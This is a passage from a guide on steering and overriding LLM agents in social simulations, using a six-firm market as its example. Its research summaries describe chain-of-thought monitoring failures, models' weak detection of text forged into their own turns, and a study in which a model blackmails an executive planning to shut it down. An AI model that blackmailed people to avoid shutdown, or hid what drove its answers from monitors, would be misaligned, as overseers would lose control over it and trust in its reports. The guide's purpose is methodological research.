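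Young also found that models that think in a separate text before answering are much more likely to acknowledge the hint there than in the final answer. By a keyword count, about 87.5% of the thinking texts mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. A display that stores only B's message to A could therefore miss the most informative part.

The problem persists in newer models. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* (Redwood Research, 2026) tested thirty models, including Claude Fable 5 and several versions of GPT-5.6. All of them sometimes followed incorrect hints, and the GPT-5.6 models did so relatively often but rarely said so. Users of many recent models also see only a summary of the reasoning, so an operator may be unable to read the original.

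The exact percentages deserve little weight because they depend on how one judges whether a text acknowledges a hint. The Redwood researchers got much lower rates for DeepSeek-R1 when they used an older model as the judge than when they used a newer one on the same texts. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

A model's written reasoning can omit influences on its answer even when the model can't solve the problem without that reasoning. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) found this in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, which tested four models from the Qwen and Gemma families on difficult tasks, including medical diagnosis. In some cases, a model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right diagnosis without writing out its reasoning. The patient's sex still influenced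 at least 19% of the correct answers in these cases, and a clinical attribute influenced at least 24%, but the reasoning almost never named either as an influence. A model may need the text to work through laboratory values, for example, while the patient's sex affects the answer separately.

Anthropic, by contrast, reports that Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning reflects its later behaviour well. This can be true even if the reasoning leaves out some influences, because it can indicate what the model will do without listing every cause.

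Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, separated these questions in simulated poker games, which are closer to a market than exam questions are. When agents stated their decision in a labelled field, their action contradicted it in only 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. When a simple program tried to extract the decision from free text, the apparent mismatch for Haiku rose to 26%, mostly because the program picked up options that the agent had mentioned and rejected. The display should take B's reply from a dedicated field and never infer it from B's prose.

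The weaker link was between the reasoning and the decision. In one poker hand, Haiku estimated its chance of winning at 42% and restated a rule that told it to raise at anything above about 22%, but then only called, citing the hand's "marginal strength". Such departures from its own rule made up a third of the errors that Wang could classify, and 99.5% of them were too cautious. Telling the model to apply the rule mechanically cut them from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. If B has to state its facts, its rule and its reply in separate fields, an operator can spot a reply that doesn't follow from the rule without knowing how the model works internally.

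An agent's stated reason can also be sincere but based on a misreading of the other side. In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents negotiate over five issues, with each side's priorities hidden from the other. The agents reached a deal 96.2% of the time but identified their partner's top priority only 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. They were almost as confident when wrong as when right. If B refuses A because "A only cares about volume", the operator can check that claim against A's actual profile, which B can't see.

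### Checking a reason by changing it

The text alone can't show what influenced B, so the operator has to test B's stated reason. The easiest step is to check the facts. If the records show that A delivered on time more often than C, the stated reason is false, whether or not it was sincere. If the facts hold, the operator can change the factor given as the reason and ask again. A position paper, *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026), describes a test of this kind, which changes the factors cited as decisive in the model's reasoning and compares its new behaviour with what that reasoning implied.

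Li, Chen and colleagues offer a good model for such tests. They froze each finished negotiation and asked about it repeatedly, changing one thing at a time, for a total of 2,880 queries. In one test, a model with a stake of its own read a transcript and named a negotiator's top priority. On the same transcript, its accuracy was 66.6% when its own priorities matched the negotiator's and 51.6% when they were reversed. The readers were partly projecting their own interests onto the negotiator, and nobody could have detected this from a transcript.

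In the six-firm simulation, the operator can return to the checkpoint before B's reply and run B's model on the same text 20 times. Suppose B refuses A in 18 of those runs. The operator then gives A the same delivery record as C, changes nothing else, and runs the model another 20 times. Suppose B now refuses A in 9. Deleting the records instead would be a worse test, because B might react to the gap.

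Bürger and colleagues estimate the smallest share of refusals that a factor must have influenced as (p₁ − p₀) / p₁, where p₁ is the refusal rate with the factor present and p₀ the rate without it. In this case the share is at least (0.90 − 0.45) / 0.90, or one half. The formula assumes that B would refuse for unrelated reasons no more often with the original records than it does without the difference in records. The result is also rough because each condition had only 20 answers, and the true gap between the two rates could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 70 percentage points.

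The result describes B's refusals in general. It can't show whether the delivery records influenced the refusal in the original run. Bürger and colleagues stress the same limit for their own method. If B had still refused 18 times out of 20, the records might have played no part, or B might have had a second reason that was enough by itself to make it refuse.

The operator should also vary things that B didn't mention, such as the order of the two offers or the tone of A's message, because the text may leave out what influenced B. It's best to list these changes before starting, since someone who tries enough of them will eventually find one that seems to matter by chance.

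Even when a reason passes these tests, the operator learns only about the model, not about the people it simulates. In a small study of sunscreen concepts with 94 human respondents, *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators* (2026) found that simulated reasons could be fluent and plausible without matching the reasons people gave.

The purpose of the override determines how much of this testing is worthwhile. An operator repairing a fault needs to know whether it affected the reply, but B's motive matters much less in a what-if scenario.

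## Choosing how strongly to intervene

An operator who knows why B refused A can often change that reason instead of overriding the refusal. If B preferred C for its punctual deliveries, learning that A has bought more trucks might be enough to change B's mind, and B would still be making the choice. Other interventions leave B less choice, or none. The table lists them from weakest to strongest.

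| Intervention | Who decides B's reply | What other firms can notice | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the surroundings | B | The change itself, if it affects them | Raise the limit to three partners |
| Add an event or message | B | Everything if it is public, nothing if only B receives it | Announce that A has won a large order |
| Change B's profile | B, with different preferences | Public details at once, private ones only through B's behaviour | Make B value steady demand above punctual delivery |
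| Instruct B privately | B, under pressure from the operator | Nothing, unless B mentions it | Tell B to favour firms it has not worked with |
| Take over B's role | A person who sees what B sees | B's messages, which may change in style | Have a person answer A and C |
| Replace B's decision | The operator | Only the new replies | Write in an acceptance of A and a refusal of C |

The interventions are ordered by how much control the operator takes over B's reply. A weak intervention can still change more of the run than a strong one. For example, a higher partner limit leaves every choice to the firms but alters the market for all six of them until round 10, whereas replacing B's two replies changes nothing else in round 4. Duration also matters, because a person who plays B for six rounds makes far more of its decisions than an operator who overrides it once.

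### Changing what B knows or what B is like

Changing an agent's surroundings affects the agent by changing its options. In the stadium simulation by Li and colleagues, each agent read a ranked list of the exits it could reach, so a new exit could attract an agent by appearing on that list. Raising the partner limit would similarly let B accept both A and C. But B would then no longer have to choose, so researchers couldn't use this change to see what happens when B picks A over C.

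An event gives agents new information but no new options. *SocioVerse2* (2026), a framework for simulating societies over long periods, lets researchers schedule an event or a broadcast for a chosen step. The operator can therefore announce A's large order at the same step in several runs.

*YuLan-OneSim* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator for up to 100,000 agents that offers several of these interventions during a run. A user can broadcast a message to every agent, or can edit a single agent's profile, interview it, or guide it towards a particular behaviour. The experiments test other parts of the simulator, so they don't show how reliably agents respond to these interventions.

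YuLan-OneSim divides each profile into public attributes, such as name and occupation, which other agents can read when they interact, and private ones, such as personality and preferences, which they can't. The effect of editing B's profile therefore depends on which kind of attribute the operator changes. If the operator makes B care more about steady demand, the other firms can learn of it only from what B does. If the operator changes B's line of business, they can see that at once, and A might withdraw its offer before B answers. A profile edit also lasts, so B would bring its new preference to every round from 4 to 10. Restoring the old profile after round 4 would not undo what B had already done or erase what it remembered.

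The operator could edit B's memory instead. In a demonstration from *COGENT* (2026), a design for simulated computer users, an agent with an empty memory needed six inputs to open the file manager, while one that remembered the icons opened it with its first click. Editing memory is riskier in a market, because other firms remember the same events. If B recalls a successful partnership that A has no record of, their next conversation may not make sense.

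Profile edits may also have less effect than the operator intends. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (Fan, Murugan and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of giving an agent a trait such as altruism. It used four tasks, including the ultimatum game, in which an agent is offered part of 100 tokens and can accept or leave both sides with nothing. A simple persona description in the prompt often changed behaviour less than adjusting the model's internal activity directly, though the gap narrowed when the prompt included worked examples or asked for step-by-step reasoning. Direct adjustment requires access to the model's internals, which operators lack for most commercial models. The study tested single agents, not a market, but an operator who rewrites B's profile should still check how much B's answers change.

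A private instruction puts more pressure on B than a private message, because developers train language models to follow the instructions in their prompts. But delivering an instruction or message doesn't guarantee that it has an effect. In one test by Luo and Guan, the program recorded that six of the 22 residents had received a notice meant only for staff, but a search of the next two steps found none of the notice's key terms. The search looked only for those terms, so a resident could have acted on the notice without using them.

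An intervention can also be stronger than the operator intended. Luo and Guan's program at first misclassified some announcements as movement orders, because the Chinese syllable it used to recognise an order (meaning "to" or "arrive") also occurs in the words for "receive" and "visit". They fixed the fault and repeated six runs. If operators type their commands in ordinary language, the program should show them which kind of intervention it is about to make.

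### Playing B or replacing its reply

A person who takes over a role makes the agent's decisions but has only the agent's powers. *Simulating multiple human perspectives in socio-ecological systems using large language models* (Zeng, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation of land-use policy in which language-model agents represent institutions and a conventional model calculates how land users respond. A person can replace any of the institutions. When that institution's turn comes, the simulation pauses until the person submits a text, which the other agents read.

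One person tried the system, first as an observer and then as the researcher who interprets data for the other institutions. In the final phase, this person recommended giving agriculture 70% of the budget and the environment 30%. An agent representing an environmental group objected, and the agent at the top of the hierarchy gave agriculture 45% and the environment 55%. As the researcher, the person could argue for a different split but could not override the decision the way an operator could have.

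Role-taking can show how a person would answer in B's position, or let someone experience that position, but it gives no evidence about how B's model would choose. The other agents may also react to the change of player. Zeng and colleagues suspected that the agents would give a person's short message less weight than other agents' long arguments, so they provided an AI assistant that could draft reports. They didn't test this suspicion, and the person submitted the assistant's inaccurate claim that the meat supply had fluctuated significantly.

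Telling the other agents that a person is playing could also change how they behave. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) divided 64 agents into two groups and had them share out points. The agents favoured their own group when the other group consisted of agents, but showed no significant favouritism when the instructions described the other group as human. Firms that know a person is playing B might therefore treat it differently, even if the person replies as B would have. The operator should describe B to the other firms in the same way in every run they plan to compare.

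With a full override, the operator writes the reply, and the other firms should learn only what they could have observed. *Toward Social World Models* (2026), which describes a system for interactive films and games, gives the example of one character handing another a cup. If a user halts the handover, the character holding the cup experiences the pause, the other character knows only what it could see, and an absent third character learns nothing. In the market, A would receive an acceptance and C a refusal, while E would hear of neither unless the market publishes its deals. B may still go back on the reply later, because the operator chose it and B did not.

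### How AgentDynEx inserts a nudge

The most detailed evidence on weak interventions comes from *AgentDynEx* (Ma, Sahni and colleagues, 2025), a system that keeps small social simulations on course. The figures here are from the July 2026 version.

Ma and colleagues first ran 28 simulations without intervening, in four settings that included a classroom and a search for prom dates. Only six finished within 25 minutes without a logical lapse or an impossible action. In some runs, the professor never set a deadline and the students waited for it indefinitely. In another, friends planning a surprise party noticed a bird and discussed it until the run ended. Sixteen runs produced what Ma and colleagues call a notable dynamic, which is behaviour that fits an agent's character but isn't specified in its instructions, such as cheating on homework. Only four runs both finished and showed such behaviour.

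In AgentDynEx, the user defines milestones, such as "homework 1 assigned", and failure conditions, such as students trying to submit work through a website that doesn't exist. Every 60 seconds, a language model checks the logs for problems. If it finds one, it either moves an agent to another room or has an agent say something, whichever is less disruptive.

The repair works because agents in GPTeam, the underlying simulator, respond to events stored in a database. GPTeam records every move and remark as an event. Agents observe the events in their own room, add them to memory, revise their plans and act. To make a nudge, AgentDynEx adds an event to the database. If the professor has forgotten the homework, for example, it adds an event in which the professor announces it. The students in the room treat the announcement as something that happened and decide for themselves whether to do the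 work, put it off or cheat.

The repair that Ma and colleagues call a nudge is a nudge for the students but an override for the professor, because the program supplied the professor's words. The program also overrides any agent it moves to another room. If an operator inserts a message in which A tells B about its large order, A has made a statement that its model did not generate, and A may later contradict it. A notice from the market would give B the same information without attributing a statement to any firm.

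### What nudging achieved

The main test used seven scenarios, including a debate competition, a school election and a group of friends planning a trip. Each had three to seven agents and five milestones. Ma and colleagues ran every scenario once under each of six conditions, for 42 runs. The conditions combined three kinds of nudging (none, automatic, or manual by a human operator) with two set-ups (original and revised). The program produced the revised set-up by reviewing a 25-minute run without nudges and correcting the problems it found.

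| Condition | Mean milestones completed, out of 5 | Completed milestones with a notable dynamic |
|---|---|---|
| No nudging | 0.71 | 3 of 5 |
| Automatic nudging | 2.43 | 11 of 17 |
| Manual nudging | 3.00 | 14 of 21 |
| No nudging, revised set-up | 1.14 | 5 of 8 |
| Automatic nudging, revised set-up | 2.71 | 13 of 19 |
| Manual nudging, revised set-up | 4.86 | 22 of 34 |

Both kinds of nudging clearly beat no nudging. With the original set-up, the gap between manual and automatic nudging could easily be due to chance (p = 0.49). Revising the set-up did little by itself, but it raised the score for manual nudging from 3.00 to 4.86. Ma and colleagues explain that with a poor set-up, the human operator spent much of the time correcting the same basic faults that the program corrected.

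In one scenario, which resembles the six-firm market, students had to form pairs for assignments but kept forgetting their commitments and agreeing to work with someone else. Without nudging, this continued throughout the run. With automatic nudging, the program had the professor step in and help the students settle their pairs. The agents ran on GPT-4, a 2023 model, and newer models may forget fewer commitments.

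These scores measure progress through a planned sequence of milestones, and the nudges were aimed at those same milestones. The scores show that small interventions can get a stalled simulation moving, but not that the resulting behaviour is more realistic.

Ma and colleagues also conducted five case studies in which graduate students who had worked as teaching assistants simulated classroom conflicts they had experienced. Of 17 automatic nudges, 12 moved the simulation towards its next milestone. The other five had no effect because the program repeated itself before the agents had responded to the previous nudge. They also say that none of the 17 changed where a simulation ended up. They would have needed to rerun the simulation from the same moment without the nudge to establish this, and a nudge that frees a stalled run has to change its ending in some way.

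### Whether nudging left emergent behaviour intact

Ma and colleagues conclude that nudging didn't reduce emergent behaviour. Across all conditions, 60 of the 91 milestones completed with nudging (66%) included a notable dynamic, compared with 8 of the 13 completed without it (62%). They found no statistically significant difference between the conditions.

That result doesn't show that the rates are equal, because 13 milestones are too few to detect any but a very large difference. A rough calculation from the pooled counts suggests that the effect of nudging could be anywhere from lowering the rate by about 20 percentage points to raising it by about 30. The real uncertainty is greater because milestones from the same run are not independent.

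Three of the authors did the scoring because they thought outside scorers would lack the expertise and most cases were clear. The procedure they describe doesn't hide from the scorers which runs had nudges. The measure is also coarse, because a milestone counts the same whether it contains one small surprise or several. It can't show whether nudging replaced one kind of unexpected behaviour with another.

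Intervention suppresses some emergent behaviour by design. In one of the early classroom runs, all the students decided to plan a vacation instead of finishing school. Ma and colleagues regard this as a simulation that went off course, which makes sense for a study of homework rules, but it might be the main result in a study of why students leave. Similarly, if the six firms began to fix prices instead of competing, nudging them back to ordinary trading could remove the run's most important finding.

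### People notice more but may steer

Ma and colleagues argue that people are better than the program at detecting trouble because they notice slow drift and missed opportunities. When the friends planning a trip began by discussing their budget, the program kept pushing them to choose a destination, because choosing one was the first milestone on its list. The human operator let them settle the budget before returning to the destination.

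But people also want a run to end a certain way, and Ma and colleagues write that "intent makes it easy to do more than nudge". The automatic system can intervene in only two ways, which limits both what it can repair and how far it can steer. The study didn't measure how often the human operator steered, so the claim that people are tempted to do so is an argument rather than a finding. It is consistent with Millennium Challenge 2002, in which controllers who were free to script any event ended up ordering surrenders.

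A designer could let a person decide when to nudge while the program limits what a nudge may contain. For example, the operator of the six-firm market might be allowed to release any fact from a list written before round 1, but not to write new ones during the run.

### Picking the weakest intervention that serves the purpose

Before intervening, the operator should decide which part of B's decision has to change (its options, information, preferences or the reply itself) and use the weakest intervention that changes only that part. For example, telling B about C's shortage is enough to test how B uses information. To find out how a more cautious firm would choose, the operator has to edit B's profile, because news about C would not change B's character.

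The operator also has to accept B's answer. An operator who nudges B, then instructs it, then rewrites its profile until it accepts A has chosen the outcome as surely as with an override, and has left more side effects in B's memory. It's better to fix the number of attempts in advance. To learn how often a nudge works, the operator can repeat the same nudge from the checkpoint instead of adding stronger ones to the same run.

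Studying the effects of the acceptance itself requires a full override. Suppose the operator wants to know whether A survives to round 10 with B as its partner. After a nudge, B might still refuse, leaving no partnership to observe. If B accepted because of the news about A's trucks, that news might also lead B to give A better terms in later rounds, and the operator couldn't separate the effect of the partnership from the effect of the news. Writing in an acceptance of A and a refusal of C avoids this problem, because B enters the partnership with the same information, preferences and instructions as in the placebo replay.

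## Rejecting or adding a collaboration

An override has to replace B's two replies and also correct their effects, which the program stores in partner lists, accounts, plans and the memories of at least three firms. If it misses one of these, the firms continue the run with different versions of what happened in round 4.

### Adding a partnership between A and B

The best time to intervene is after A and C have made their offers and before the program delivers B's replies, because no firm has acted on them yet. An operator who decides later should first restore that moment from a checkpoint. The procedure then has six steps:

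1. Confirm that A's offer is still open and that both firms have a free place. B has one and A has two.
2. Mark the offer as accepted and copy its terms into a new partnership record: equal shares of the joint profit until round 10.
3. Reduce the free places to zero for B and one for A.
4. Reopen C's offer. B now has D and A as partners, so it must decide on C again, and the rules allow only a refusal.
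5. Replace the messages, plans and memories that depend on the old replies.
6. Deliver both replies and continue the run.

The program should apply steps 2 to 5 as a single operation, so that if one part fails, none of it takes effect.

B originally turned A down because it preferred C, but it now turns C down because it has no room for another partner. The trajectory should include the second reason, or a later reader may count the refusal as evidence that B disliked C's offer. B's model can write the message to C, since the program will reject any acceptance. If firms in this market may drop partners, B could instead end its partnership with D to make room for C. The operator should decide beforehand whether to allow this, because it would change a second partnership in the same round.

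The table lists what has to change together. The last three rows matter mainly when the original replies have already gone out.

| Item | State after the override | Contradiction if it stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Partners and free places | B has D and A; A has B and one free place; C is not B's partner | B has three partners, or A offers a place it no longer has |
| Terms | A and B both hold the agreed terms | The map shows a partnership, but the program never shares the profit |
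| B's plan and memory | B accepted A and refused C | B prepares deliveries for C |
| A's memory | B accepted | A repeats its offer in round 5 |
| C's memory | B refused, and C's place is free | C waits for goods from B and looks for nobody else |
| Money and goods | Whatever B and C exchanged is back with its owner | C has paid for a partnership that it doesn't have |
| Offers to other firms | A's later offers, made because B refused it, no longer stand | E accepts one of them, and A ends up with too many partners |
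| Public notices | The market announces A and B, not B and C | E congratulates B on its deal with C |

### Changing what the firms remember

Memory is the hardest item to change, because a reply affects more than the entry that records it. After accepting C, B may have planned a delivery to C or told D about its new partner. In *STALE* (2026), a benchmark of 400 scenarios in which an assistant's memory of its user is out of date, models had particular trouble when one change made other memories wrong too. Even when they recognised that a memory was outdated, they did not always act on the update. Questions that assumed the old fact also misled them easily, and E's congratulations could mislead B in the same way.

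Adding the new memory beside the old one is therefore not enough. *MoM* (2026), a design for agent memory, treats a replaced record as history, not as an active memory. An override needs a stricter rule. B's memory should contain only the acceptance, and the original refusal should go into the change log, where no agent can read it. Otherwise B could discover that it once gave a different answer.

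*Mutable Transcripts* (2026) describes a quicker way to edit a history, in which a person states the change in ordinary language and a language model rewrites the entire conversation to match. This might catch indirect references that a search for the word "refused" would miss. But the model can also alter terms or messages that should stay the same, so the operator needs to compare the two versions before using the new one.

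### Rejecting or cancelling a partnership

Rejecting a partnership before it begins is nearly the reverse of adding one. Suppose B accepted A in the original run and refused C for lack of space. If the operator changes that acceptance to a refusal, B has room for C and must decide on its offer again. B's model should make this decision unless the operator's question requires a particular answer.

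Cancelling a partnership already under way can mean ending it or erasing it. Suppose B and C became partners in round 4, C sent B 20 units of material in round 5, and B has used 12 of them by round 6. If the operator ends the partnership in round 6, both firms remember working together, the 12 units stay used, and the partnership's terms determine who owns the other 8. The operator also frees a place at each firm and cancels any deliveries still due. As a quick check, the six firms' total money and materials should be the same immediately before and after the change.

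Erasing the partnership is much harder. Without it, B could not have used the 12 units or sold anything made from them, and whoever bought those goods would have bought something else. Other firms may also have relied on the partnership. In one of Gao and colleagues' SCSimulator runs, firm 8660 agreed to work with firm 4838 and cited 4838's existing partnership with firm 8610 as a sign of credibility. If an operator deleted the link to 8610 by hand, 8660's decision would rest on a partnership that never existed. To erase a partnership, the operator should return to the point before it began and rerun the later rounds.

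An operator who ends a collaboration must also attribute the decision to someone. In SCSimulator, the firm that sends the termination request is the one that ends the partnership. If an operator ends a partnership between firms B and C by writing the request in B's name, C may avoid B afterwards. A notice from the market would spare B the blame, but both firms would also learn from it that an outside authority can dissolve partnerships.

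### Why B may go back on an acceptance it did not write

Even if every record shows that B accepted A, B's goal is still to get reliable deliveries, and its context still shows that C is more punctual. B may therefore reverse the decision as soon as it can.

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) studied how models respond to prefills, which are text that someone else writes into the model's side of a conversation. They started with 1,527 harmless choices, such as indie games or blockbuster games, and kept only those on which a model gave the same answer to seven wordings, which left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5.

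In the test most like an override, the conversation already contained the question and a complete answer, forged in the model's name, arguing for the option the model normally rejected. The user then asked for one final answer. Two other tests supplied the start of the model's reasoning or the first words of its reply.

They measured noticing and reverting separately. A model counted as reverting if its final answer abandoned the forged position. To test for noticing, they asked the model afterwards whether anyone had inserted any of its earlier text, and it had to answer "me" or "not me" without reasoning first.

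When its past turns were forged, Opus 4.5 kept to the forged answer about two-thirds of the time. It reverted without noticing the forgery in 28% of cases, and noticed but kept to the forged answer in only 4%, so noticing was neither necessary nor sufficient for reverting. It never flagged text it had really written as forged.

In just over half of the reversions after a forged turn, the model gave its usual answer without mentioning the earlier one, which Wang and colleagues call "silent drift". In other cases, it presented the reversal as a change of mind. After a forged answer in favour of open-plan offices, Opus 4.5 chose a private nook and explained, "My first answer leaned toward what sounds good socially", although it had never given that answer. Similarly, B might accept A in round 4 and then negotiate with C in round 5, with or without an invented explanation.

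Noticing and reverting also depended on different things. Across the three tests, the odds that Opus 4.5 would revert were about 32 times higher when the inserted text opposed its preference than when the text matched it. When another model reworded the inserted text, the odds of noticing rose almost fivefold, but the likelihood of reverting hardly changed. An operator who copies B's style can therefore make a forged acceptance harder to spot, but B will still be about as likely to abandon it.

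Warning the model that some of its text might not be its own made both noticing and reverting much more common. With forged past turns, the warning also made Opus 4.5 abandon its genuine answers 12% of the time, up from 1%. Instructions to the six firms should therefore not mention that an operator may edit their messages. Edited messages should also pass through the same code as unedited ones, because Opus 4.5 sometimes cited stray formatting tags as evidence of tampering.

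These percentages are not forecasts for B, because the user in the study invited a fresh answer to a trivial question, whereas B would have a partner, enforced terms and a reason to honour them. But B might also have a stronger preference about a partnership that leaves it worse off than a model has about video games.

### Evidence from other models

There is less evidence on newer models. In a separate test by Wang and colleagues, models read conversations in which the researchers had replaced one reply with text from another source. Claude Opus 4.6 was the best of 14 models at distinguishing these replies from originals. Given one of each, it would rate the replacement as more suspicious about 80% of the time. When the researchers only asked the models to continue the conversation, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 rarely objected to the replaced reply, and the other models never did.

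Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is slightly more susceptible to prefills than Sonnet 4.6. The result comes from an alignment assessment, so it may have little bearing on ordinary business decisions, but it suggests newer models aren't always harder to lead with inserted text.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, tested whether models recognise their own words by placing identical text in the model's own turn, the user's turn or the system instructions. Of 25 openly available models, 13 processed the text differently when it appeared in their own turn, and seven of these could also say that it was theirs. The models had not necessarily written the text, so these results depended on its position. A guessing game included a message in which the writer claimed to have chosen the secret number. Some models acted as the chooser when this message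 was in their own turn and as the guesser when it was in the user's. An operator should therefore put B's acceptance exactly where the program would have stored a genuine one.

Models also respond to their own writing in ways they don't report. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) found that chat models were far less uncertain about the next word when reading their own text than when reading text from elsewhere. The effect was almost absent in the smallest models. A forged acceptance might therefore make B's next message less predictable even if B doesn't object, although the study measured uncertainty about words, not decisions.

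A model that reacts to tampering rarely identifies the cause. Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, replaced every "the" in a model's answer with an odd word such as "scarf" while the model was writing. All 19 models tested became less certain of their next words, and most answers became incoherent or fixated on the odd word. The models said that a word had been replaced in fewer than 0.1% of replies. When they commented on the oddity, they usually blamed a typo, a joke of their own or a mistake in the user's question. This tampering was much cruder than inserting a fluent acceptance, but it shows why B's account of a strange message is unreliable.

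B probably wouldn't notice either if someone edited its private reasoning along with its reply. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) told four open models that someone might have altered their reasoning. The models detected changes only slightly better than chance, and often missed the removal of the entire second half of their reasoning. The leading commercial models might do better, but their developers don't let outsiders insert reasoning. In any case, B's failure to object is weak evidence that the override has held.

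### Rewritten and resampled replies

The wording of an acceptance may affect how well B keeps to it. An operator can write the acceptance by hand or resample it, which means rerunning B's model from the same point until it produces one.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) compared these methods in scenarios where a model could expose private information or blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. They inserted sentences into the model's reasoning that expressed doubt, ethical concerns or other reasons to hold back. Some were handwritten, and others came from other models or from the same model in a different context. For the resampled version, they had the model continue many times from the point of insertion and picked a sentence with the intended meaning.

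The handwritten sentences and those borrowed from the same model in other contexts had little effect on the model's final decision. The resampled ones had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. A handwritten sentence left the nearby reasoning unaffected in 24.5% of the blackmail cases, compared with 11.4% for a resampled one. The borrowed sentences worked no better than the handwritten ones, so the acceptance has to fit B's situation in round 4 as well as match B's style.

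These results concern sentences in the middle of a single model's reasoning, not messages between firms, but the likely explanation applies to both. A model usually receives its earlier reply only as text, so a handwritten acceptance would have the same effect as a resampled one if the two matched word for word. Resampling helps because it produces wording that follows naturally from what came before.

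Macar and colleagues also found that a deleted idea often reappeared later in the model's reasoning. If an operator deletes B's remark about C's punctuality, the idea will probably reappear too, because B can still read the delivery records.

Some edits to a history have no effect on the final result. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) took 237 conversations in which a model had done worse than when it received the whole task at once. They replaced one earlier reply at a time with "Acknowledged", then replayed the user's remaining messages. Most replacements didn't change the result, but 63.7% of the conversations contained at least one reply whose replacement improved it. The five models included GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. The study kept the user's messages fixed. In a market, A and C would respond to B's new reply, so one edit could have wider effects.

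Resampling can take many attempts and can bias later rounds. In the earlier example, B refused A in 18 of 20 runs, so the operator would need ten attempts on average to get an acceptance. If B never accepts in 50 attempts, its true acceptance rate could still be as high as about 6%. When B does accept, its reasons, such as a belief in A's promise to serve B first, will influence later rounds if the operator keeps them in B's memory. As with repeated nudges, the operator should limit the attempts in advance and record how many it took.

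### Four ways to carry out the override

Depending on the question being studied, the operator can rewrite B's message, resample it, give B a reason to accept (a nudge, for example), or have the program impose the partnership. Only rewriting and imposing are overrides in the strict sense, because the other two leave the choice to B's model.

| Method | Effect on B's later behaviour | Question the run answers |
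|---|---|---|
| Rewrite B's message | B has the same preferences as before and may drift back towards C | What happens if B accepts A and nothing else about B changes? |
| Sample again until B accepts | B is probably less likely to drift back, but carries the reasons that came with the acceptance | What happens on the occasions when B would choose A by itself? |
| Give B a reason to accept | B also uses the new information or preference in later decisions | Does this reason change B's mind, and what follows if it does? |
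| Enforce the link in the environment | B cannot undo the link but knows that it did not choose A, and may cooperate poorly | What happens if someone imposes the partnership? |

Rewriting is the best starting point for testing whether A survives with B as its partner. The operator can improve the wording by taking it from a resampled acceptance, without the reasoning behind it. The program should then enforce the terms as it would for any other partnership. If firms can normally leave their partners, B should be free to leave A, because locking only this partnership would make the run a test of an imposed partnership.

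Enforcement makes sense when the real event would also be imposed from outside, such as by a court order or a shared owner's decision. B should then see a notice that the market has paired it with A until round 10, rather than an acceptance written in B's name. The notice is accurate and gives B no false memory to contradict.

### Checks for the next two rounds

B's first chance to go back on the acceptance comes in round 5. The other firms read its messages a step later, so their reactions may not appear until round 6. The operator should check both rounds:

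- **Before round 5:** Read the exact text that A, B and C are about to receive. A and B should each list the other as a partner on the same terms, C should have a free place, and nothing should mention the old replies. No firm should have more than two partners.
- **During round 5:** See whether B sends A what the terms require, whether A has stopped asking B for a partnership, and whether C has begun to look elsewhere. Check B's private plan for deliveries to C.
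- **During round 6:** Compare B's treatment of A with its treatment of D. Late deliveries or unusually short messages to A may be signs of silent drift, particularly if B is also approaching C again.

The operator can also ask a separate copy of B to name its partners and the terms of each collaboration, so that the question doesn't enter the run. Asking whether B wrote the acceptance is a bad idea, because the question suggests tampering and B may invent an answer.

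An override can succeed even if the partnership ends early. If B tells A in round 6 that it is leaving because of late deliveries, and the rules allow this, B has treated the partnership as real and its departure is part of the result. If B instead ships goods to C as though it had never accepted A, the operator should first look for a leftover record of the old deal, correct any they find, and run the rounds again. If every record is consistent, B has reverted by itself, and the run can't show how A would have done with B as a working partner.

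## When to ask for confirmation

If each of the six firms makes three decisions a round, ten rounds contain 180 decisions. Checking each one for half a minute would add an hour and a half to the run, so the operator has to choose which decisions to check before they take effect.

### Two kinds of confirmation

A simulation can pause before an agent's decision takes effect so that the operator can approve or override it, which protects against faults in the agents or the program. The interface can also ask operators to confirm their own changes, which protects against slips such as selecting all six firms instead of firm B.

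| Event | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| B reads different terms from those A sent | Pause | Later rounds would build on the fault |
| B reaches the reply that the operator planned to replace | Pause | The new reply has to go in before the old one goes out |
| B chooses between two valid offers | None | The run exists to show such choices |
| The operator edits one reply and can undo the edit | None | A slip costs a few seconds |
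| The operator edits all six profiles | Confirmation prompt | A slip affects every later decision |
| The operator saves over an earlier branch | Confirmation prompt | The earlier continuation is lost |
| The operator lets an agent send real email | Confirmation prompt, then a pause before each message | No reset can recall a sent message |

Published advice on working agents supports most of these choices. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that an agent stop when an action is irreversible, ambiguous or outside its ordinary scope, and that it use drafts and dry runs where possible. By the same logic, an interface that saves every change as a new branch needs no warning about overwriting. When a prompt is needed, it should state how many agents the change affects and let the operator apply, edit or skip the change, as WhatIf does.

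An agent that acts for a user, such as a shopping agent, should ask before choosing among several valid options, because the user's taste should decide. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervising web-browsing agents were frustrated when an agent made such a choice without consulting them. This advice doesn't carry over to a simulation in which the agent acts for itself.

### A rule for pausing

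A pause is worthwhile if it saves more time than it takes, or when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the decision needs changing, d is the chance that the operator notices this during the review, L is the number of minutes lost if someone finds the problem later, and c is the number of minutes the review takes.

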